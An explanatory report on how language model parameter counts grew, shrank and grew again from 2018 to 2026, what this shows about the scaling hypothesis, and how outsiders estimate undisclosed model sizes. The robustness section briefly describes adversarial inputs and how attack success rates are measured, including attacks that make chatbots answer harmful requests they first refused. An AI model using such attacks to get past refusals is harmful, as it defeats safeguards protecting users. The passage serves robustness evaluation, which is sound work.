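# What growth in language model parameter counts shows about the scaling hypothesis

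## The scaling hypothesis and what a parameter count measures

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every piece of text that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Between 2018 and 2026, developers made these networks many thousands of times larger, and the larger ones were mostly better at answering questions, writing code and solving problems. The scaling hypothesis, an ambitious interpretation of that record, holds that simple neural networks grow steadily more capable, and eventually generally intelligent, when people make them larger and train them on more data with more computing power. The usual measure of a network's size is its parameter count, which is not quite as simple a number as it looks.

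### Parameters, tokens and loss

A parameter is a number inside the network that training adjusts. The network turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, often dozens, which multiply them by parameters and add up the results. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer. In a mid-sized transformer, according to a University of New Mexico guide to AI, roughly half the parameters are in feed-forward layers, which work on each position in the text separately. About 38% are in attention layers, which carry information between positions, and 5 to 10% are in the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each entry in the model's vocabulary.

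Those vocabulary entries are tokens, the units of text that a model reads and predicts. Each is typically a word or part of one. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the average length of a token in English as about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that it has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words. The parameter count depends almost entirely on the network's shape. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates it as 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the list of numbers each layer passes on. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 173.9 billion parameters. An embedding table for its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens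 adds 0.6 billion.

The embedding table hardly affects the parameter count of a very large model, but it makes up nearly a third of the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 125 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues leave embeddings out of their counts because the relation between size and performance is much cleaner without them. Two papers can therefore correctly report quite different sizes for the same small model, depending on whether they count embeddings.

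Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters after each batch of predictions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats (using natural logarithms) or 1 bit (using base 2). At a probability of one tenth, the loss would be 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. Lower is better, and a loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of one.

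### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, there is a handy rule:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For GPT-3 the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, which would take a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second roughly ten years. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³ because they start from the less rounded figure of 174.6 billion parameters. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another inside the attention layers, which Brown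 and colleagues estimate is typically under 10% of the total for models of this kind.

Training compute depends on N multiplied by D, so a parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much training a model has had. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of the training set for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as 18 trillion tokens. If the 14-billion-parameter version saw all of it once, its training took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly five times as many as GPT-3's, although the model is less than a tenth of GPT-3's size.

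Mixture-of-experts models further weaken the link between parameter count and compute. Parts of such a network consist of many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component chooses a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total. It uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, and its model card gives the number of parameters active for any one token as 104 billion. The compute rule uses the active count, so although Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many total parameters as GPT-3, by the 6N rule it does less arithmetic per token. It is not obvious which count should be treated as "size" for the scaling hypothesis, since the parameters left idle for one token still store information used for others.

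### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The best-known statement of the hypothesis is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay that the independent writer Gwern Branwen wrote in response to GPT-3. Branwen distinguishes two forms of the hypothesis. The strong form holds that once researchers find an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks and so much data. On this view, powerful networks are weak networks made bigger, much as the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. Branwen thought that OpenAI had bet the company on this strong form.

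Branwen, an outsider, ascribes the weak hypothesis to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which might have put it differently. It too holds that general intelligence will need very large networks, but it adds that researchers must still invent the right algorithms, one by one, for abilities such as memory, exploration and planning. Each algorithm can then be scaled up. On this view, computing power matters mainly because it helps researchers search for those algorithms.

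The strong form of the scaling hypothesis rests on an observation that Branwen calls the "blessings of scale". Problems common in small networks tend to vanish in large ones: training becomes more stable, the network generalises better to new cases, and abilities appear that nobody designed. The main evidence is GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Its predecessor GPT-2 could barely do this, although both models were trained only to predict the next token. Branwen's explanation is that "neural nets are lazy". A network will memorise answers or rely on superficial cues for as long as that works. A general method of addition takes up as much space as tens of thousands of memorised sums, so at first the network memorises sums. But it cannot store every sum on the internet, and with enough data the general method takes up less space than the memorised sums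 would.

Many of the essay's examples, though, are not about parameters. In one, game-playing agents that train on hundreds of levels learn those levels individually and get worse at others, while agents that train on thousands begin to handle levels they have never seen. The difference there was the variety of the data. The scaling hypothesis was always about model size, data and compute together, and a parameter count measures only model size.

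### Why predicting text might require understanding

To explain why predicting the next word might lead toward intelligence, Branwen follows a model's loss through training, measured here in bits per character (the numbers are illustrative). Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning that "e" is common, "z" is rare and spaces turn up every few letters lowers it to about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to appear together, so that "Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely, lowers it below 3. At around 2, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

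After that, further improvements are harder to learn and reduce the loss by less. A model that can't tell whether Janelle, who is eating ice cream, should be "he" or "she" makes a mistake any reader would notice at once. But the mistake is a single letter, and fixing it everywhere lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether a character died ten sentences ago lowers it by far less than that. Branwen estimates that humans predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and the best models of the time were more than 0.4 above that. That small gap had to account for everything the models lacked, including cause and effect, common sense, and the motives of a dozen people at a dinner party. A model that closed the gap would predict every passage as well as a person could, including trick questions, and Branwen asks on what grounds anyone could then deny that it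 understood.

The human figure is less certain than the argument requires. The essay quotes an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character for English. At the top of that range the gap disappears, which would mean that models in 2020 already predicted text as well as people do, and nobody believed that.

Branwen admits he found the whole argument unconvincing for years because it felt like a magic trick. Computer science has other methods that can solve everything in principle but would need a computer larger than the universe, and pretraining might have been another. The subtler lessons might have required more text than exists, or the models might have been far too small. The architecture might have been incapable of abstraction and stalled at a mediocre level, or training might have kept adding facts without ever producing reasoning.

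Branwen replies that GPT-3 worked. This is a fair answer to the worry that the method would never work, but it doesn't address whether the method will stall or run out of text at larger scales. The essay also extends the trend to estimate the compute needed for human-level prediction, an extrapolation Branwen called irresponsible. Assuming from a handful of benchmarks that GPT-3's error was about twice a human's, Branwen arrived at 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10²⁹ operations.

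### Three claims that travel together

Arguments about scaling tend to slide between three claims, and evidence for one often ends up as support for another.

The first claim, which this report calls the loss claim, is that pretraining loss falls predictably with scale. If it is right, a larger model trained with the same recipe and enough data will have a lower loss than a smaller one, by an amount that researchers can calculate beforehand. Kaplan and colleagues found such a regular fall across a huge range of sizes, and added that it must flatten out eventually. The claim is about loss, not intelligence, and a big training run whose loss missed the forecast would count against it.

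The ability claim is that useful abilities follow from lower loss. If so, larger models in a family should do better at tasks they weren't trained for, roughly in step with their loss. The GPT-3 models did so on most tasks, but not all. The claim gives no way to predict when a particular ability will appear. Branwen knew of nobody who had quantitatively predicted when GPT-3's abilities would arrive, or who could say what the next drop in loss would bring. The Janelle example shows why this is hard to predict. Loss is an average over all text, and the errors people care about most barely affect it.

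Branwen overstates how much the loss fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Branwen says it halved, from 3.3 to 1.73, and wonders what a further 30% drop might do, but the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was closer to a quarter. This error doesn't refute the argument, since one could say that the new abilities took a smaller drop in loss than Branwen thought, but the mistaken figure is a poor basis for guessing what the next 30% would bring.

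The sufficiency claim is the strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that scaling will produce general intelligence without new ideas. It predicts that larger models built in essentially the same way will correct whatever errors large models still make. It is also by far the hardest claim to test. A believer can explain any failure by saying that the model was not big enough yet or that its architecture was not scalable after all. And when a laboratory changes its methods while enlarging its models, a success does not show whether the new methods or the larger size caused it.

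Someone who holds the weak hypothesis can accept the claim about loss and most of the claim about ability, and reject only the claim that scale is sufficient. Supporters of the weak and strong hypotheses therefore both expect bigger models to score higher, so a chart showing this can't distinguish between the two. Stronger evidence would come from models that differ in size but use the same method, or from a fault that persists while everything else improves.

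### Where robustness comes in

One possible fault of this kind is that these systems are easy to trick. An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen to make a model fail. For example, a filter might correctly mark an email as spam, but an attacker adds ten tokens of gibberish to the end, trying different combinations until the filter lets the message through. A human reader would recognize it as spam just as easily as before.

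Branwen expected scale to make models more resistant to adversarial inputs, and wrote that training on more and harder tasks yields "ever more human-like performance, generalization, and robustness". This fits the picture of the lazy network. If size and data force a model to learn the task itself instead of relying on superficial cues, a string of gibberish should no longer change its answer. In a follow-up two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen listed this resistance among the still speculative blessings of scale and predicted that the largest image models would confirm it. In a note added in 2025, Branwen called it "not yet proven" and wrote that researchers had dropped the question, partly because the field had moved to small models. The forecast was about vision, so applying it to language models is a further step, though a natural one for anyone who thinks that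 larger models understand text better.

The standard measure is the attack success rate. For tasks with two possible answers, Howe and colleagues define it as the share of inputs the model got right before the attack that it gets wrong afterward. If a filter sorts 950 of 1,000 emails correctly and an attack then flips 190 of those, the rate is 190 out of 950, or 20%. The calculation leaves out the 50 emails that the filter got wrong before the attack. This matters a lot when comparing models of different sizes, because small models often make more ordinary mistakes. If those counted, a large model could look more robust merely because it was better at the task.

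To adapt the measure for chatbots, the researchers take harmful requests that the chatbot at first refused, apply the attack, and have a second language model judge whether the chatbot now answers. In either version, the rate depends on how hard the attacker tries, so comparing two models' rates is of little use unless both faced the same attack with the same effort.

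## How parameter counts grew, fell and grew again, 2018 to 2026

The largest language models of 2018 had a few hundred million parameters. In late 2026, the largest one that anyone could download had 2.8 trillion. Sizes rose more than a thousandfold in two years, then grew more slowly, and after 2023 the leading models probably shrank for a while. The table lists models that set size records or came close, along with a few from the period when sizes fell and the period when they grew again.

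| Year | Model | Maker | Total parameters | Active per token, if fewer | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 117 million | | Disclosed |
| 2018 | BERT (large version) | Google | 340 million | | Disclosed |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | | Disclosed |
| 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | | Disclosed |
| 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion | | Disclosed |
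| 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | | Disclosed |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | | Disclosed |
| 2021 | Switch Transformer | Google | 1.6 trillion | 1 of 2,048 experts | Disclosed |
| 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | | Disclosed |
| 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion | | Disclosed |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | about 1.8 trillion | unknown | Estimated |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | | Disclosed |
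| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | Disclosed |
| 2025 | Grok 3 and Grok 4 | xAI | 3 trillion | unknown | Stated by Elon Musk |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Disclosed |
| 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | 675 billion | 41 billion | Disclosed |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Disclosed |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Disclosed |
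| 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Disclosed |
| 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | 1 trillion | 49 or 52 billion | Disclosed; reports differ on the active count |
| 2026 | MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | Disclosed |

Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights (its trained parameters) in late July 2026, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. No larger open-weight model had appeared by early December. MiniMax M4's parameter count came within about 2% of Kimi K3's. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reported the launch on December 4, but MiniMax had promised the weights and not yet released them.

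The highest parameter count given for any released model is 3 trillion, for the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4. The figure comes from Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who said in November 2025 that the upcoming Grok 5 would have twice as many, 6 trillion, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, so a bigger one may well be in use.

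The table's order changes considerably when models are ranked by active parameters. PaLM, from 2022, then has the highest disclosed figure because it is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Kimi K3 uses less than a fifth as many per token. Models also had very large total parameter counts years before 2026. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists GShard, a Google system from 2020, at more than 600 billion. Switch Transformer reached more than half of Kimi K3's total in January 2021. It used little compute per token because each of its expert layers sends a token to a single expert.

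### Growth before and after 2018

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) fitted exponential trends to the sizes of 238 notable machine-learning systems, including vision models and game-playing programs as well as language models. From 1952 to 2018, model size grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, or roughly a quarter, and doubled every 39 months. From 2018 to 2022, it grew by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly eightfold, and doubled about every four months.

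In their abstract, Villalobos and colleagues say that parameter counts grew by five orders of magnitude in the four years of the later period. Their fitted rate gives only 3.6, because the largest models lay far above the line. A single line fits those years badly (its R² is 0.31), and they suspected that there were two trends. Models below 20 billion parameters grew by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, while those above 70 billion showed no trend. GPT-3 was far larger than earlier models when it appeared in 2020, and the very large models that followed it were on average no larger. There were only 27 of these very large models, though, and the researchers warned that splitting so small a sample risked overfitting.

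The table shows OpenAI's models growing by roughly 1.6 orders of magnitude a year from GPT-1 to GPT-3, and by under 0.4 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, using the estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and December 2026, the largest publicly stated size rose from 1.8 to 3 trillion, or about 0.06 orders of magnitude a year, which is slower than the rate before 2018. Undisclosed models could raise this figure, but to match the old pace of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, the largest would now need around 4,000 trillion parameters.

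### The gap between 20 and 70 billion

Villalobos and colleagues also noticed that hardly any notable model had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. To check whether chance could explain this "parameter gap", they simulated 10,000 datasets in which size followed a smooth exponential trend with random scatter, and recorded the widest gap in each. They estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around 1 in 100,000. The gap still looks like more than chance, although 10,000 simulations can't directly establish a probability that small, and the evidence was much weaker for language models alone, where the probability was 0.02.

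Part of the gap came from how the researchers built the dataset. They included only the largest model from each paper, which left out a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM and a 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA, a Korean model. They also left out a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic because it did not meet their criteria for notability. But these choices don't explain why so few teams made a model of that size their largest.

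One of the two explanations they favoured was about hardware. Training takes much more memory than running a finished model, so a single graphics processor (GPU) of the time could train a model of only 1 or 2 billion parameters. A server with 8 or 16 of these chips could manage about 20 billion. To go further, a team had to split the model across several servers connected by a slower network, which meant rewriting much of its code. Once it had done that work, it had little reason to stop at 30 billion. However, the practitioners they corresponded with did not mention this threshold as a major factor in their decisions, which weakens the explanation.

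Their other explanation was competition. GPT-3 was ten times larger than Turing-NLG, the largest language model before it, and researchers who wanted to beat it mostly tried models at least as big. A third explanation, that rich companies trained the largest models and everyone else trained the small ones, was less convincing, because top laboratories also trained many small models but hardly any mid-sized ones.

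The researchers expected the gap to close within a couple of years, and it did. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family of 2024, for example, includes a 32-billion-parameter model. While the gap lasted, though, developers chose sizes partly for reasons that had little to do with how ability depends on size. If a company trains a 175-billion-parameter model because its rival has one, the choice is poor evidence that 175 billion was the right number.

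### Why leading models shrank after GPT-4

If the earlier trend had simply continued, models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by late 2024. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024) that they had shrunk instead. Judging by the speed and price at which the companies served the models, Erdil estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Erdil thought the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two, but even then both models would be far smaller than GPT-4.

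The open-weight models gave firmer evidence because their sizes are public. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both scored above the original GPT-4 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Llama 3.3 came out less than two years after GPT-4 and, if the estimate of GPT-4's size is roughly right, has about 4% as many parameters.

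GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, while the two open models are dense and use all of theirs. This would mean that computation per token fell less than total parameters did. Llama 3.1 405B, which is also dense, may use more computation per token than GPT-4 did.

Erdil gave several causes, starting with the surge in demand after ChatGPT. A company trains a model once but pays to run it for every answer. Running a model takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training it, so the running costs overtake the training cost once the model has processed about three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 45 trillion. A company that expects its model to process far more than that can save money by training a smaller model on more text than would be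 compute-optimal. Meta did this with its 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, so training compute rose roughly sevenfold while the parameter count stayed the same.

Distillation lets a small model perform better than its size would suggest. Developers train a large model, then train a smaller one to match it, using either text the large model wrote or the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably both distilled from larger models. If so, their parameter counts understate how much size contributed to their abilities, because developers had to train the larger models first.

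The rule for splitting compute between size and data had also changed. The 2020 formulas from Kaplan and colleagues favoured very large models, but DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that smaller models trained on more data did better for the same compute. This change could lower sizes only once, because a laboratory that follows the Chinchilla rule still makes its models bigger each time its compute budget grows.

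Test-time compute gave developers another reason to want smaller models, which generate tokens faster. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token it shows the user, a speed that once kept pace with a human reader becomes ten times too slow. Erdil thought this had pushed OpenAI in particular to shrink its models. The timing doesn't quite fit his explanation, because GPT-4o came out in May 2024, four months before OpenAI's first reasoning model, though the company may have planned ahead.

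Finally, Erdil pointed to synthetic data, which is training text that a model generates. Developers can use a lot of compute to produce each token, for instance by having a model work through a problem at length and then training on the result. This increases the compute that goes into a model without making the model larger. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned in a similar way from games it played against itself.

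Erdil did not try to measure how much each cause contributed, and the laboratories have not published their own accounts. Each cause is a reason why a company with a fixed budget might get more from spending it on something other than model size, and none implies that larger models had stopped being better. These causes make parameter counts a less reliable way to track the scaling hypothesis, but they do much less to weaken the hypothesis itself, which also covers data and compute.

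### The return of very large models

Chinese developers led the return to larger models. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reported a model with 1 trillion parameters in July 2025. By the following June, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) described a general push into models of that size, helped by lower costs and keen investors. MiniMax made one of the largest jumps, from 428 billion parameters in its previous flagship, M3, to 2.7 trillion in M4. A model of that size would have been the largest in China when *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) reported the plan on July 8, eight days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

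The size of some reported jumps depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) described the model as about seven times the size of Qwen3.5, which Alibaba had released in February. But it was about 2.4 times the size of Qwen3-Max, a closed model with about 1 trillion parameters that Alibaba already had in 2025.

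Mixture-of-experts designs made larger models affordable again. Kimi K3 has nearly seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B and needs enough memory to hold them all, but it uses only about a quarter as many per token as Llama does. This has helped lower prices. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, while Mistral AI lists its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 at $2.10. Better chips and software account for some of the difference, and the two companies' profit margins may differ, but running costs, which pushed sizes down after 2023, clearly no longer rule out trillion-parameter models.

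xAI's sizes are harder to follow. If Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters in 2025, it is odd that Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) described a new 1.5-trillion-parameter Grok in June 2026 as about three times the size of the production model. That implies a production model of only 0.5 trillion. In September, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), Musk gave 2.5 trillion for Grok 4.8. Perhaps xAI shrank the model it served and then enlarged it again, which would repeat the industry's history in miniature. Or the figures may refer to different kinds of model. Musk's statements don't settle it.

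### Two forecasts from December 2024

Erdil expected models to stop shrinking. In the first of two predictions, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. These models were probably due in the first half of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the prediction remains unresolved.

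Erdil's prediction did poorly among the 2025 models whose sizes are public. Grok 3 was above 1.8 trillion parameters if Musk's figure is right, but Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max and Mistral Large 3 were all well below. Those three came from companies with much less computing power than OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about GPT-5. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell just short in 2026, and open-weight models passed 1.8 trillion only with Kimi K3, a year after the period Erdil had named. The 1.8 trillion figure for GPT-4 is also an estimate. If GPT-4 was much smaller, several of the models that fell short would have exceeded its size.

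The other forecast gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the first next-generation releases. Counted from mid-2025, that period ends in mid-2028 and is about half over. Tenfold growth in three years means growing about 2.15 times a year. Moonshot's models grew faster than that, by 2.8 times in the twelve months between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, but Kimi K2 was much smaller than the largest models. Tenfold growth from Grok's 3 trillion parameters would mean a model with 30 trillion.

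Nothing close to that is public. Musk said in April 2026 that xAI was training models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters, according to 新智元, but did not specify which would become Grok 5. xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 and had not done so by early December. Even the 10-trillion-parameter model would be only about 3.3 times the size of Grok 4. Erdil looks likely to be right about this one, although a very large release from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could change that if the company disclosed the model's size.

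### What the sizes are evidence of

The return to larger models after 2024 is stronger evidence that developers valued size than the first period of growth was. In 2019 a laboratory that wanted a better model had few well-tested alternatives to making it bigger. By 2025 it could use distillation, train for longer or let the model reason at greater length. Several companies used those methods and still enlarged their models, so they evidently expected the extra parameters to be worth the money.

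Some of that money buys publicity, because a high parameter count attracts attention whether or not it improves the model. Moonshot advertised Kimi K3 as the first open model in the 3-trillion class. Mistral nicknamed its model "Le Chonk" after a joke about an imaginary, gigantic French model had spread online. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that some versions of the joke gave the imaginary model more than 30 trillion parameters.

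Training also did not break down as models grew. Kimi K3 works at about 24,000 times the size of GPT-1, although Villalobos and colleagues thought it conceivable in 2022 that models beyond a few trillion parameters would prove a considerable challenge, perhaps because computers would lack the memory. But size alone did not make networks easier to train, contrary to what Branwen's "blessings of scale" would suggest. The Kimi Team trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without one loss spike, a sudden rise in error that can spoil a run. They credit a new technique, which they developed because the training method they wanted to use was unstable. A supporter of the weak scaling hypothesis could fairly cite this as a case where scale needed a new algorithm.

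The table cannot show that size made the models more capable, because too much else changed. Kimi K2 trained on about fifty times as many tokens as GPT-3 and used about ten times the compute, with fewer than a fifth as many active parameters. For Kimi K3, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* reports that changes to the architecture, training methods and data made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as in the previous generation. The extra 1.8 trillion parameters therefore can't be credited with the whole improvement from K2 to K3.

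Mistral Large 4 improved without changing size. After previewing the model in early October 2026, Mistral gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful attempts. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, rose from 28% to 41%, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral's chart of these results also shows Kimi K3, which has nearly three times the parameters, scoring 21%. Mistral presumably chose a test that favored its model, so the chart doesn't establish a general ranking of the two, but it is better evidence of the 13-point gain.

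The record also probably leaves out large models that turned out mediocre. Villalobos and colleagues counted a system as notable if it had over 1,000 citations, improved on the best result in some task, saw important practical use or had recognised historical importance. A mediocre model would probably meet none of those conditions, and its maker might never announce it. A few disappointments are public. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion parameters, in April 2025 and then postponed it. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest chat model in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for developers within five months. Neither case proves that greater size failed to improve the models, since Behemoth may have had other faults and OpenAI cited the cost of running GPT-4.5 as its reason for withdrawing it.

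Selection bias can make the advantage of size look smaller than it is. Thousands of teams have trained small models and only the best became known, while very few teams have trained a model with a trillion parameters. The known small models are therefore unusually good for their size. But selection bias can only favour the claim that training never broke down, because a company whose giant model fails halfway through training has nothing to release and little reason to publish the details.

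## Estimating the size of models whose makers do not disclose it

OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count in 2020 but did not disclose GPT-4's, and Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their best models either. The most likely reason is competition. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining losses of the company's models in November 2026 and admitted in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Anthropic replied with a loss curve of its own, and its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data. A parameter count would also give rivals a rough idea of what a model costs to run.

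Outsiders have tried to estimate a model's size from how fast and cheaply a company serves it and from how many obscure facts it can reproduce.

### Price and serving speed

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the parameters it needs from memory and multiply by them. A bigger model therefore takes longer to produce each token, or needs more chips to match a smaller model's speed. The company running the model can share each fetch among many users by processing their requests together, which lowers the cost but makes each user wait longer. A model's size thus limits the combinations of speed and cost it can achieve, and a model that is both fast and cheap is probably fairly small.

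Erdil applied this reasoning to GPT-4o in December 2024. OpenAI served that model at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to the original GPT-4, reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30 per million. Erdil calculated how fast and at what cost GPT-4 and hypothetical smaller versions of it could run, assuming that OpenAI used Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip per hour. A model had to be far smaller than GPT-4 to run comfortably at over 100 tokens per second. After allowing for OpenAI's profit margin, Erdil thought GPT-4o seemed to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which gives the estimate of around 200 billion. Erdil's margin of error, a factor of two either way, makes the range roughly 100 to 400 billion.

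The profit margin is a large unknown, and it matters even more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic served that model at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought a very well-optimised system might serve even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price, but only at break-even. Since Anthropic presumably charged well above cost, its model had to be smaller than GPT-4, and 400 billion parameters was a reasonable guess. If Anthropic had been selling at cost, the same speed and price would be consistent with a model several times larger.

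The method also has trouble with mixture-of-experts models. Serving speed depends heavily on how many parameters a model uses per token, and Erdil's hypothetical models were all scaled-down versions of GPT-4. If GPT-4o used a smaller share of its parameters per token than GPT-4 did, its total could be well above 200 billion. *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, by Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, takes a more statistical approach, comparing parameter counts with input prices for models of known size. It finds a positive relationship, but prices also fall as chips and software improve, so the relationship would need regular updating.

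Training compute gives another, looser limit. In December 2026 Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, this figure includes post-training. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, a model trained on an assumed 50 trillion tokens could have at most about 330 billion active parameters. This limit rules out very little, because at Kimi K3's ratio of total to active parameters, such a model would have about 9 trillion parameters in total. A commenter on the post also pointed out that Anthropic said only "most", so its largest models could have used more compute.

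### Counting stored facts

A model can work out the answer to a sum, but it has to store a fact such as the year a small town in Maine was founded. If any of about 500 years is plausible, storing the right one takes about 9 bits of information. Earlier experiments had found that language models hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a founding year takes up between two and five parameters, however well the model reasons. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this to estimate a model's size by asking it many obscure questions and inferring from its score how many parameters it has.

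Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. One question in the easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, one in the fifth asks when Eliot, Maine, was founded, and one in the seventh asks which country contains Tadekho Hill. Many of the harder questions name a little-known computer scientist and ask for the person's field, along with a paper, colleague or institution to show that the model isn't guessing. Li sorted the questions using six reference models, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest reference model that could answer it, and questions that none of the six could answer went into the seventh tier.

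Li then gave the test to open-weight models of known size and fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the parameter count. In the current version of the paper, which uses 93 models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, turning that line around gives:

N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

N is the number of parameters in billions, and A is the model's score, the average share of questions it answered correctly across the tiers. A score of 0.719 gives 1 trillion parameters, and a score of 0.878 gives 10 trillion. GPT-5.5 scored 0.826, which gives an estimated size of about 4.7 trillion. Raising the score by about five percentage points doubles the estimate.

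To check the formula, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line and predicted the omitted model's size. The typical prediction was off by a factor of about 1.5, and 86% were within a factor of three. For a new model, the 90% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it, which for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters.

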